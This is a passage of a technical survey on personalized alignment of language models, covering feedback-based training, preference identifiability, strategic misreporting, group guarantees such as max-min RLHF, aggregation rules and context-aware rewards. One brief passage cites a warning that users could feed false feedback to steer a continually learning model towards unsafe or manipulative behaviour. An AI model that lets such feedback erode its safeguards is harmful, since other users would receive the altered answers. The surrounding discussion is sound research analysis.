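
Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general response quality, and improved slightly on tests of other skills. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got a little worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the original responses, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%. Qwen3-8B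 improved less when trained on unselected conversations. When the user's next message was unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the values of A_i were close to zero.

One personalization experiment used Qwen3-8B both to simulate a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries and to judge the results. The judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. This matched or exceeded the original model's performance when its prompt included a full description of the user.

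In another experiment, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. With SDPO, the model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. Kleine Buening and colleagues plot the recovery but don't state how many interactions it took. They also trained one model on three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each, and it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

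The simulated users were told to comment briefly on how well each response matched their profile and on nothing else, whereas most real messages in WildChat contain no feedback. A real user whose tastes changed might therefore take much longer to make that clear. The judge was also told to ignore factual accuracy, so these tests wouldn't detect a model that became less accurate as its style improved.

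### What an even split means

More feedback doesn't always reveal what people want. Suppose half of all users choose a warm reply and half choose a blunt one. Every user may be indifferent between the two, or each half may strongly prefer the reply it chose. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a developer with only one anonymous comparison per user can't distinguish these cases, however many users there are.

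They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, b_u · ψ(x,y), where b_u holds user u's weights. Let half the users have weights b and the other half −b. For any two responses, write d = b · (ψ(x,y₁) − ψ(x,y₂)). The share of users who choose the first is

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). This holds for every pair and every b, including b = 0, where nobody cares at all.

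Letting people choose among three responses breaks the tie. Suppose the only feature is warmth, scored 1 for a warm reply, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a blunt one.

| Users | Any two replies | Warm, neutral and blunt together |
|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Half with weight 2, half with weight −2 | 50%, 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

Users with opposing preferences rarely choose the neutral reply, so its low share shows that they are divided. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that the whole distribution of weights can be identified if infinitely many users each make one choice among three responses, given enough variety in the responses and some mild conditions. They also report better results in practice with choices among three.

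The theorem describes the population, so it can show that half of users want warmth but not which half. To personalize, a developer still needs to know something about each user. The impossibility result also depends on having only one comparison from each person. If the developer knows which comparisons came from the same user, users with opposed preferences can be told apart because each chooses consistently.

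Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, get a similar result without assuming any formula for the reward. They also allow for people who have no preference but must choose anyway. For a given question, let m_u be the probability that user u prefers the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m_u, is the overall leaning.
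- τ, the variance of m_u across users, is lasting disagreement.
- α is how often people have no preference, or would rather not answer.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ, because the first response is chosen a fraction (1 + μ)/2 of the time. These choices are consistent with any values of τ and α that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². An even split therefore has at least three possible explanations.

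| Explanation | τ | α | Users who change their answer when asked again | Users who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two halves disagree | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again measures τ, and letting people abstain measures α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ/2

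Asking each user the same question twice would resolve the earlier case in which 73 of 100 users chose the warm reply. Two different users disagree 39% of the time whatever the explanation. If everyone leans mildly towards warmth, people will disagree with their own earlier answers just as often, but if 73 always want warmth and 27 never do, nobody will change their answer. The method assumes that the noise in a person's two answers is independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the disagreement between users will look more lasting than it is.

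Saravanan and colleagues propose treating disagreement as noise when τ and α are both low, personalizing when only τ is high, and asking further questions or abstaining when α is high. They tested this rule only on synthetic data. It worked well with all three kinds of feedback but barely beat chance with anonymous choices alone.

However, a high τ doesn't always mean that personalizing will help. In the earlier example where users prefer the first option with probability 0.6 or 0.99, personalizing gains nothing. But τ is 0.152, just above the 0.15 threshold used in the synthetic tests, so following the rule would mean personalizing.

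The guarantee also requires a lot of data. It needs about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers and 61,000 anonymous ones to classify one question correctly with 95% confidence, when τ and α are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but people rarely send a language model exactly the same prompt, so a developer would have to combine similar questions.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that even minimal information about annotators can improve a shared policy, and that full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best one.

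### The scale of a user's reward

Even unlimited comparisons from an identified user leave part of the reward undetermined. The Bradley–Terry model with a separate κ for each user is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = σ( κ_u · [ r(x,y₁,u) − r(x,y₂,u) ] )

As with a shared reward, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They can show how much a user prefers the warm reply, but not whether the user likes or hates both replies.

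The data also determine only the product of κ_u and the reward gap. Someone who chooses the warm reply 88% of the time may have κ = 1 and a gap of 2, or κ = 4 and a gap of 0.5. In the first case the person has more at stake, and in the second they choose more carefully. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because choices depend only on differences, but this only means that adding the same constant to every reward leaves choices unchanged. With κ fixed at 1, doubling the rewards so that a gap of 1 becomes 2 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 73% to 88%.

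Setting κ to 1 for everyone is therefore an assumption about how people compare. In the college example, the higher-income students gain 0.1 from general advice and the lower-income students gain 0.9 from grant advice. Suppose the first group has κ = 10 and the second κ = 1. Fitting with κ = 1 for both gives gaps of 1.0 and 0.9, so the two groups seem to have about the same amount at stake. Weighted by group size, the fitted gaps favor general advice by 0.80 to 0.18, while the true gaps favor grant advice by 0.18 to 0.08.

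Training a separate policy for each user removes the need to compare users, but the scale of the reward still matters if there is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Fitting κ_u · r instead of r has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by κ_u, so people who choose more consistently get more strongly personalized responses.

To compare users, a developer has to add an assumption, such as equal κ or equal ranges of utility. The developer could instead ask everyone to weigh responses against a common standard, such as how many minutes they would wait for a better answer. But a minute doesn't matter equally to everyone, so this method still requires an assumption about how users value time.

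### When users gain by misreporting

So far, feedback has been honest. Users who know how a system uses their feedback may do better by exaggerating or lying. An and Du give a formula for this motive in auctions, where they call it regret. In the terms of personalized alignment, it becomes

max over f′ of J_u( π(f′, f_others) ) − J_u( π(f_u, f_others) )

Here f_u is user u's honest feedback, f′ is any other feedback they could give, and J_u measures how well the resulting policy serves them. The difference is the most the user could gain by lying. An and Du warn that estimates of this gain can be too low, because a computer search may miss the lie that benefits the user most.

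When each user has a fully separate objective, other people's feedback does not enter it. If honest feedback lets the system learn the user's reward and choose the policy that maximizes J_u, lying cannot get the user a better policy and can only make the system serve them worse.

That argument requires the system to maximize exactly what the user cares about. The penalty for departing from the reference policy can restore the user's motive to misreport. Suppose the reference policy gives warm and blunt replies equally often, β = 1, and the user's true reward gap is 1 in favor of warm replies. Honest comparisons lead to warm replies 73% of the time. A user who raises the fitted gap to 3 by pretending to be more consistent gets them 95% of the time.

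Under a pooled reward, users can gain at one another's expense by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count, which pooled training follows in theory, can reward this. In the earlier example with 23 users, C wins with 25 votes, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Nine users prefer B to C and C to A. If two of them falsely claim to prefer A to C, C drops to 23 and A rises to 22, so B wins. But if five do it, A wins with 25, the result they like least. Successful manipulation therefore takes some knowledge of how others will answer.

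Ratings make exaggeration easier. If the higher-income students in the college example rate grant advice 0 instead of 0.5, its average rating falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and general advice wins with 0.50. The higher-income students gain 0.1 each, while the lower-income students lose 0.9 each. If students instead vote for one of the two kinds of advice, nobody has a reason to lie, since a false vote can only help the advice the voter likes less. But votes don't record how much the grant advice matters to the students, so the developer has to choose between feedback that shows how strongly users feel and feedback that is hard to exaggerate.

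Most personalized systems fall between these extremes because their users share parameters. If training weights users by how much feedback they provide, someone can gain influence by rating more often. One person's effect in a large population is usually tiny, but an organized group could have a larger one.

Users can also give false feedback to remove safeguards. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that SDPO by itself doesn't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. If the developer trains one model on everybody's conversations, such feedback can change the answers other people receive.

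## How do groups of users enter the objective?

Developers bring groups into the objective for three reasons, which papers often conflate. A single student may give too little feedback to learn from, so the developer pools it with feedback from similar students when estimating the reward. The developer may also want to guarantee that the assistant serves lower-income students well, even if they are a small minority, and this guarantee changes what the policy maximizes. And sometimes everyone has to receive the same answer, as when a school posts one page of advice on its website, so the developer can't treat people differently.

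### Pooling feedback from similar users

To get round sparse feedback, Xie and colleagues suggest exploiting similarities between users. (They also describe people who share a purpose only for a moment, which is a matter of context.) A common formula treats the population as a mixture of K types, each with its own reward r_k:

r(x,y,u) = Σ_k λ_{u,k} · r_k(x,y), with λ_{u,k} ≥ 0 and Σ_k λ_{u,k} = 1

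This has the same form as PReF's weighted sum, except that each base reward belongs to a type of user. If each person belongs to exactly one type, λ_{u,k} is the probability that user u is of type k, given their feedback so far. If people are blends of types, it is the share of type k in user u's taste. Suppose one type prefers the warm reply by 2, another prefers the blunt reply by 2, and a user has equal weights on both. This user is indifferent if they are a blend, but if they belong to a single type, they strongly prefer one of the replies, and it would be worthwhile for the developer to ask another question to find out which.

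Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, treat users as blends. They start from the ideal point model, a psychological theory in which each person has a favourite point in a space of possible responses and prefers whatever lies closer to it. With signs arranged so that a higher reward is better, one version of their formula is

r(x,y,u) = −‖ f(x,y) − f(a_u) ‖², where a_u = Σ_k λ_{u,k} p_k

The network f places responses in the space, a_u is the user's ideal point, and the p_k are prototypes that all users share. Suppose warmth is the only dimension, f leaves warmth values unchanged, and the two prototypes are at 0 and 1. A user with weight 0.7 on the warm prototype has an ideal point of 0.7. They prefer a reply with warmth 0.5 to one with warmth 1, because the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.09. When f is linear, multiplying out the squares shows that this reward equals the weighted average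 of the prototypes' rewards plus a constant for each user. PAL is then an instance of the mixture formula. A new user needs only K weights, but PAL can't represent a user whose taste is more extreme than every prototype.

PAL works well when the researchers build the types of user into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups with different tastes, and PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for one shared reward. On real judgments of summaries, its accuracy barely changed with the number of prototypes: 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen, Rege and colleagues suspect that the annotators in such datasets are too alike. The project behind the summary data kept only annotators who agreed well enough with its researchers, and in a popular image dataset, users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them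 judged. But P-RLHF, with individual embeddings and a much larger model, reached 61.7% on the summaries, so PAL may also have missed some real differences.

### How large should a group be?

A larger group gives the developer more data but fits each member less well. Suppose each of G members compares the warm and blunt replies n times, and the developer uses the group's average reward gap for all of them. The mean squared error for one member is then roughly

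4/(nG) + v · (1 − 1/G)

Here v is the variance of the members' true gaps, and 4/n is the approximate error variance from one person's own n comparisons when that person is nearly indifferent. As the group grows, the first term, estimation error, shrinks and the second term, misfit, grows. v usually rises too, because a larger group includes people who are less alike. Using only the person's own data gives an error of 4/n, so pooling is better whenever v is less than 4/n, which for v = 0.5 means fewer than eight comparisons per person.

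The developer can also combine the two estimates, giving the person's own estimate a weight of v / (v + 4/n) and the group's average the remaining weight. The table shows the errors for v = 0.5 and a group large enough that its average is known exactly.

| Comparisons by the user | Own data only | Group average only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
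| 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Combining the two estimates is never worse than using either alone, which supports methods such as P-RLHF that add a personal offset to a shared core.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove more general versions of this trade-off. In their first method, all users share a representation that compresses d raw features of a response into m useful ones, and each user has their own m weights. If the compression is linear, N users require about dm + Nm numbers, compared with Nd when each user is fitted separately. For 1,000 users, 4,096 raw features and 10 useful ones, that is about 51,000 numbers instead of 4.1 million. Data from all users shrinks one part of the error bound, but only a user's own data shrinks another part. They also prove that in the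 worst case no method can reduce the loss in reward faster than √(m/n). A developer can therefore use other people's feedback to learn which qualities people care about, but needs a user's own feedback to learn how much that user cares about each.

Their second method sorts users into K clusters and trains one model for each:

maximize over r_1, …, r_K: Σ_u max over k of Σ_i log P(choice i of user u | r_k)

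Each user joins the cluster whose reward best explains their choices. In the bound for this method, adding clusters increases estimation error but reduces the difference between a user's preferences and their cluster's. Fit to the training data can't determine the number of clusters, K, because an extra cluster never makes the best fit worse, so a developer has to test different values on choices left out of training. Chen, Rege and colleagues found in simulations that several prototypes could predict worse than one when each user supplied too few comparisons.

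Clustering also puts some people in the wrong group. If there are two equally common types of user and each choice indicates the right type 80% of the time, clustering based on three choices per user will misplace about 10% of users.

### Groups that already exist

A developer can skip clustering when users have already sorted themselves into groups. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses Reddit communities as the groups. It trains a policy π(y|x,g), where g is the community's name, by putting that name before the prompt during both imitation training and DPO. The same two answers about immigration can then have opposite rankings in a liberal and a conservative community.

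One dataset contains about 1.4 million training comparisons from 187 communities, with upvotes as evidence of what each community prefers. A comment counts as better than another if it was posted later and received at least twice as many upvotes. The timing matters because early comments have longer to collect votes.

Adding the community's name made a reward model slightly better at predicting these preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points for science communities, 0.3 for finance, 0.8 for politics, 1.1 for history, and 1.2 for gender and sexuality, from baselines of 63% to 66%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name was redundant where it didn't help. They also report that models trained with community names gave answers that human annotators preferred and automated metrics scored higher, and that supplying the wrong name made the answers worse.

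### Guaranteeing something to each group

A small group can do badly under a pooled reward even when the developer has plenty of data. *MaxMin-RLHF* shows this with annotators simulated by GPT-4 from two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%. At ten to one, accuracy was 42% for the second group and 72% for the first.

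The paper's proposed objective is to make the worst-served group as well off as possible:

maximize over π: min over g of E[ r(x,y,g) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The method first clusters the annotators and fits one reward per cluster, much as Park and colleagues do. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to favour that group.

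In one experiment, GPT-4 compared answers from further-trained versions of Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the original model's answers to 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one imbalance won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, but two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern.

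The larger group did no worse here, which suggests that these tests rarely involved conflicts in which a guarantee for the smaller group would harm the larger one. An earlier experiment with GPT-2 had no such conflict, because a film review can be both positive, as most of the simulated users wanted, and short, as a minority wanted.

The college example does have such a conflict. If the policy gives general advice with probability p, higher-income students get an average utility of 0.5 + 0.1p and lower-income students get 1 − 0.9p. The smaller of these is highest at p = ½, where both groups get 0.55. The overall average is then also 0.55, down from 0.60 when the policy always gives grant advice. This change is hard to justify, because each lower-income student loses 0.45 so that each higher-income student can gain 0.05. A max-min rule can favour the richer group because "worst-served" refers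 to the utility of the responses, not to social or economic position. If the reference policy already gives each kind of advice half the time, max-min training will leave it unchanged.

The max-min policy's lower average utility looks more reasonable when a group is too small to affect the average much. Suppose lower-income students were 5% of users instead of 20%. General advice would then have the highest average, 0.575, but would give these students only 0.1. The max-min policy would still give everyone 0.55. Compared with general advice, it would lower the average by 0.025 and the other students' utility by 0.05 each, but would raise the utility of lower-income students, who have the most at stake, by 0.45.

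Personalization can make the sacrifice unnecessary. If the system knows each student's income group, higher-income students get 0.6 and lower-income students get 1.0, so both do better than under max-min. The system doesn't need to be very accurate either. If it guesses the group correctly with probability q, the two groups get 0.5 + 0.1q and 0.1 + 0.9q, which both exceed 0.55 as soon as q is above one half. (Beating the average from giving everyone grant advice still requires about 69%.)

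### Which group is worst served?

Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, so they can't show which group is worst served. Adding 0.6 to both of the higher-income students' utilities wouldn't change their choices, but the max-min policy would switch to giving grant advice every time. *MaxMin-RLHF* fits its rewards to comparisons, so the group it identifies as worst served depends partly on where training happens to put each reward's zero point.

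One way to avoid this is to measure each group's shortfall from its own best response. Minimizing the larger shortfall in the college example means giving grant advice 90% of the time, which leaves each group 0.09 below its best and gives an average utility of 0.59. The constant then makes no difference, but the developer still has to assume that a shortfall of 0.09 matters equally to both groups.

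Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare groups by prediction loss instead:

minimize over π: max over g of L_DPO(π; D_g)

D_g contains the comparisons from group g, and the prompt includes the group's name or description. During training, each group has a weight that rises with its accumulated loss, and comparisons from groups with larger weights change the model more. (The paper's method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.)

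This objective does not force groups to compromise, because the prompt identifies the group being served. Ramesh and colleagues show that, in this setting, the same policy is optimal for the max-min and ordinary versions of the penalized objective. If nothing limits the policy, each group gets its own best answer. The max-min guarantee matters when groups compete for limited parameters or training time, because it then determines which groups training prioritizes.

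Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. Before preference training, the model already did badly on the two countries that later gained weight, so the amount of data per country was not the only problem. They acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

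A high loss doesn't always mean a group is badly served. If a group's members split evenly on every question, the logistic loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas it can fall to 0.20 for a group in which 95% agree. The method could keep increasing the divided group's weight even though no policy would predict its choices better. The survey experiment avoids this by treating each country's most common answer as the preferred one, which hides disagreement within the country.

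Ramesh and colleagues also warn that max-min can be too conservative and offer a version that balances worst-case against average performance. This doesn't necessarily produce a moderate policy. In the college example, the policy that maximizes a weighted average of the two criteria always gives grant advice while the worst-case criterion has less than half the weight, then switches abruptly to an even split once that weight passes half.

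Later work has looked for ways to combine preferences that need less compute. *MPO* (2025) mixes them in a post-processing step, and finds practical limitations both in max-min training and in training with fixed weights on each objective.

### One answer for a mixed audience

If everyone reads the same page of advice, the developer has to choose one response, y, for people with different rewards:

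maximize over y: F( r(x,y,1), …, r(x,y,N) )

The function F turns N opinions into one score. Any procedure that produces the page will favour some readers over others, even if nobody chooses F. An and Du make the same point about training, where a loss function acts as an aggregation rule even if the designer means to stay neutral.

Different rules require different knowledge.

| Rule | What the developer needs to know | Choice in the college example |
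|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Utility gaps on a common scale, and the size of each group | Grant advice |
| Highest utility for the worst-served group | Utility levels on a common scale | Grant advice |
| Smallest shortfall for the worst-served group | Utility gaps on a common scale | Grant advice |
| Majority vote or Borda count | The share of the audience that prefers each response in each pair | General advice |

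Voting requires the least, and Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey use only these pairwise shares. The annotators still have to resemble the audience, or the shares will be biased.

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum:

F_ν = (1/ν) · log( average over users of exp( ν · r(x,y,u) ) )

As ν approaches zero, F_ν approaches the average reward, and as ν becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest reward of any user. At ν = −5, general advice scores 0.37 and grant advice 0.54. When only the lowest reward counts, they score 0.1 and 0.5, so grant advice scores higher in both cases.

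*MaxMin-RLHF* also protects the worst-served group, but it would alternate between the two kinds of advice. It averages over responses before taking the minimum, while Park and colleagues take the minimum for each response first. Averaging first makes sense for students who ask many questions, since good and bad answers can balance out. But if the school posts a single page chosen by coin toss, lower-income students have a 50% chance of getting advice worth 0.1 to them, with no second page to offset it.

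Rules that protect the minimum are also easy to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report what percentage of their preference goes to each of two answers. One annotator truthfully reports 60% for the first answer, and everyone else reports 20%. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% for the first and 40% for the second, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the lone annotator claims 87% instead, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, which rescale to 60% and 40%, that annotator's true preference. This works no matter how many other annotators disagree.

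To encourage honest reports, Park and colleagues borrow a mechanism from auction theory. Each annotator pays a charge equal to the harm their report causes the others, which makes honesty the best strategy whatever anyone else reports. This is hard to put into practice because developers normally pay annotators rather than charge them. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charge through taxes, or that companies could adjust annotators' payments.

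Sometimes a better response removes most of the conflict. A page that covers both subjects might be worth 0.56 to higher-income students and 0.9 to the others, which would give it a higher average and a higher minimum than either kind of advice. An aggregation rule can only select from the responses the developer considers.

### Labels and clusters

The developer also has to decide how to assign people to groups. Demographic labels are available before anyone gives feedback, and outsiders can check whom a guarantee to "lower-income students" covers. Clusters based on people's actual choices can capture differences that questionnaires don't cover. But these clusters don't come with labels, so the developer may not know whom a guarantee to one of them protects.

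The college example shows what each can hide. In the earlier case, every student makes one comparison, which is right 80% of the time, and gets the kind of advice they chose.

| Group | Average utility | Members who get advice worth 0.1 to them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 0.58 | 0% |
| Lower-income students | 0.82 | 20% |
| Students who chose general advice | 0.57 | 6% |
| Students who chose grant advice | 0.75 | 0% |

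A guarantee of at least 0.55 to every group would be met with either set of groups, even though one in five lower-income students still gets nearly useless advice. Their income group's high average hides these students when groups are defined by label, and clustering groups them with richer students who made the same choice.

The experiments on guarantees mostly avoid this problem. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, the clustering placed every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had created two groups with distinct preferences and set the method to find two. In real populations, the number of types is unknown. The Reddit communities have clear boundaries, but an upvote total doesn't show how many members disliked a popular comment. A developer who keeps individual identifiers can at least check the spread of outcomes within each group as well as the average.

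## How does context enter the objective?

Treating every user separately still isn't enough when one person wants different things on different occasions. The nervous speaker wants the warm reply the evening before a speech and the blunt one ten minutes before going on stage. These choices don't contradict each other, because the circumstances differ. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic ones, which aren't. They argue that many, perhaps most, judgments about a model's responses are non-basic, because another fact about the situation could reverse them.

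A reward of the form r(x,y,u) has no room for such a reversal. If the speaker sends the same message both times, the reward gap between the two replies is a single number, which can't be positive on one occasion and negative on the other. More feedback from the speaker would only estimate that number more precisely. The reward needs another argument:

r(x,y,c,u)

### Prompt, context and user

The prompt, x, is still everything the user has written. The context, c, covers circumstances that can change between requests, such as who will read the text, and the user, u, covers whatever carries over from one request to the next.

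These boundaries can move. If the speaker types "I'm on in ten minutes", that fact is part of x and the model doesn't have to infer it. Software can also supply context that the user never mentions. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that could read the time, the user's calendar and the screen.

Some facts about a user depend on the context. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) lists expertise among the things that shape preferences, but a software engineer who is an expert on debugging may be a novice about their own diagnosis. A profile that records only "expert" will mislead the model on medical questions. For the same reason, a developer can't always add a reward for the user to a reward for the context. Doing so assumes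 that a given context shifts everyone's preferences by the same amount.

A system can fold context into u by treating one person in two contexts as two users. *PREDICT* (2024), which infers preferences from examples of a user's writing, does this in its experiments by assigning a separate, known user to each topic. This is reasonable for studying inference on its own. In a product, though, 1,000 people with five contexts each would become 5,000 users, each with a fifth of the data, and the system would have to relearn in each context anything true of a person in all five.

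### Weights on several qualities

Guan and colleagues score a response on D qualities, such as professionalism or length, and give each user a weight for each quality. In the notation used here,

r(x,y,c,u) = Σ_j λ_{u,j} · q_j(x,y,c)

The rating q_j measures how much of quality j the response has, regardless of who is reading. The weight λ_{u,j} runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the user dislikes the quality. PReF uses the same kind of weighted sum, but here the qualities have names and the user can state the weights directly.

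Context already affects the ratings, since a phrase that sounds professional in one conversation may not in another. But if two replies each keep the same ratings across two contexts, fixed weights rank them the same way in both. Guan and colleagues note that the weights may depend on context too, in which case λ_{u,j} becomes λ_{u,j}(c).

As before, the warm reply scores 1.0 for warmth and 0.2 for brevity, and the blunt reply scores 0.1 for warmth and 0.9 for brevity. The speaker's weights on each occasion are invented.

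| Occasion | Weight on warmth | Weight on brevity | Reward of warm reply | Reward of blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Ten minutes before | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The blunt reply has the higher reward whenever the weight on brevity is more than about 1.3 times the weight on warmth. If both occasions are equally common, a system that uses the average weights always gives the warm reply and earns an average reward of 0.62. Choosing the higher-reward reply on each occasion raises the average to about 0.85.

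Guan and colleagues add that the weights can also depend on the ratings. A user who normally likes short answers may want a long one if it is highly professional. The reward is then no longer a simple weighted sum, because the value of length depends on another quality of the same response.

Most researchers hold each user's weights constant across contexts because, they say, varying them is complicated to implement. With ten qualities and five contexts, each user would need 50 weights instead of ten, and few people give enough feedback to estimate even ten well. A developer could estimate fewer weights by assuming that a context changes everyone's weights in the same way, but that assumption fails for a speaker who, unlike others, wants sympathy most just before going on stage.

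### Pooling one person's occasions

A reward model that sees the user but not the context learns from the average

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = Σ_c P(c | x, u) · P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, c, u)

A model that doesn't see the context averages one person's preferences across occasions, just as a model that ignores identity averages preferences across people. Unseen context is a form of hidden context, so it causes the same errors as ignoring identity.

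The college example applies, with the same numbers, to a nurse who consults an assistant about drug doses. On 80% of occasions she has time to read and slightly prefers a detailed answer. The other 20% are emergencies, when a detailed answer is nearly useless. Detailed answers win 80% of her comparisons, but always giving short ones would serve her better on average, and matching the answer to the occasion would serve her better still. Giving her a private model would not help, because her own non-emergency comparisons outnumber those from emergencies.

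Comparing rewards across one person's contexts is easier than comparing them across people. The nurse can judge how much an emergency matters relative to an ordinary shift, but nobody can directly compare her satisfaction with a stranger's. Her choices alone don't reveal that judgment, because people in a hurry may choose less carefully, which lowers κ and makes the reward gap look small when the most is at stake.

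### Choosing a context, then judging within it

Pitis and colleagues split the prediction of a preference into choosing a context and judging the responses within it. They count the user's identity as one more piece of context, so their formula has no separate u:

r(x,y) = Σ_c P(c|x) · r(x,y,c)

P(c|x) is the probability of each context given the prompt. Write Δ for the true reward gap between two responses, Δ_c for the gap in context c, and add a hat to anything the system estimates. They then prove that

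|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_c P(c|x) · |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + Σ_c |Δ̂_c| · |P(c|x) − P̂(c|x)|

The sum with |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| measures errors in judging responses within a context, and the other sum measures errors in the probabilities assigned to contexts. Suppose the system's estimates of the speaker's gaps are exact, 0.51 the evening before and −0.45 just before the speech, but it gives the evening a probability of 80% when the true probability is 50%. It then estimates an average gap of 0.32 instead of 0.03. The error is 0.29, equal to the bound. If both contexts had favoured the warm reply, by 0.51 and 0.45, the same error in the probabilities would have changed the average by only 0.02. A system therefore needs to identify the context mainly when the preferred reply depends on it.

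A more specific context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme, a context could state which response is better, and guessing it would be as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between the extremes. They suggest that annotators might spend their time better describing the context of an ambiguous prompt than ranking responses to it.

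The Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset tests whether models can judge responses within a context. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts that reverse the preference between them. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about nutrition and history suits a nutrition class, and one about sales suits a business competition. Without the context, every model can only guess which response is preferred. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and in a small check people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time.

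The table shows how often several models chose the right response when the context was a one-sentence criterion, a scenario, or a user profile that applied to every prompt.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| The same model after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
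| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Accuracy falls as the context gets less specific, which fits the conjecture. The profile column also shows that a persistent context differs little from a user representation. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from two of the simulated user's choices, the context-trained model's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 63.7%, and it reached 76.2% with 32 choices.

These models could still ignore a context that conflicted with their usual judgment. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad responses higher, so if they had followed the instruction, their agreement with people's ordinary preferences should have fallen well below 50%. On real conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, the context-trained model agreed with those preferences 51.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

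Guessing the context of a real request proved harder than using it. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Chatbot Arena conversation, the context-trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 saw which response the person had chosen before describing the context, accuracy reached 90.9%. That figure partly reflects leaked answers, so it is an optimistic estimate of the accuracy possible with better guesses. The reversal data are synthetic, mostly English and limited to single-turn conversations.

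### Learning contexts without labels

Writing out contexts is laborious, and later work tries to avoid it. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models on ordinary comparisons, along with a router, a network that sets each model's weight for a given prompt. It then adjusts the router using a small set of comparisons with stated contexts. If two reward models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the user's actual choice, the weights become 0.8/1.1 and 0.3/1.1, or 73% and 27%. A temperature setting can make this update stronger or weaker. The router learns to produce the new weights from the prompt and context, so the correction can carry over to similar requests. Shen and colleagues report that *MiCRo* matches methods trained with full labels.

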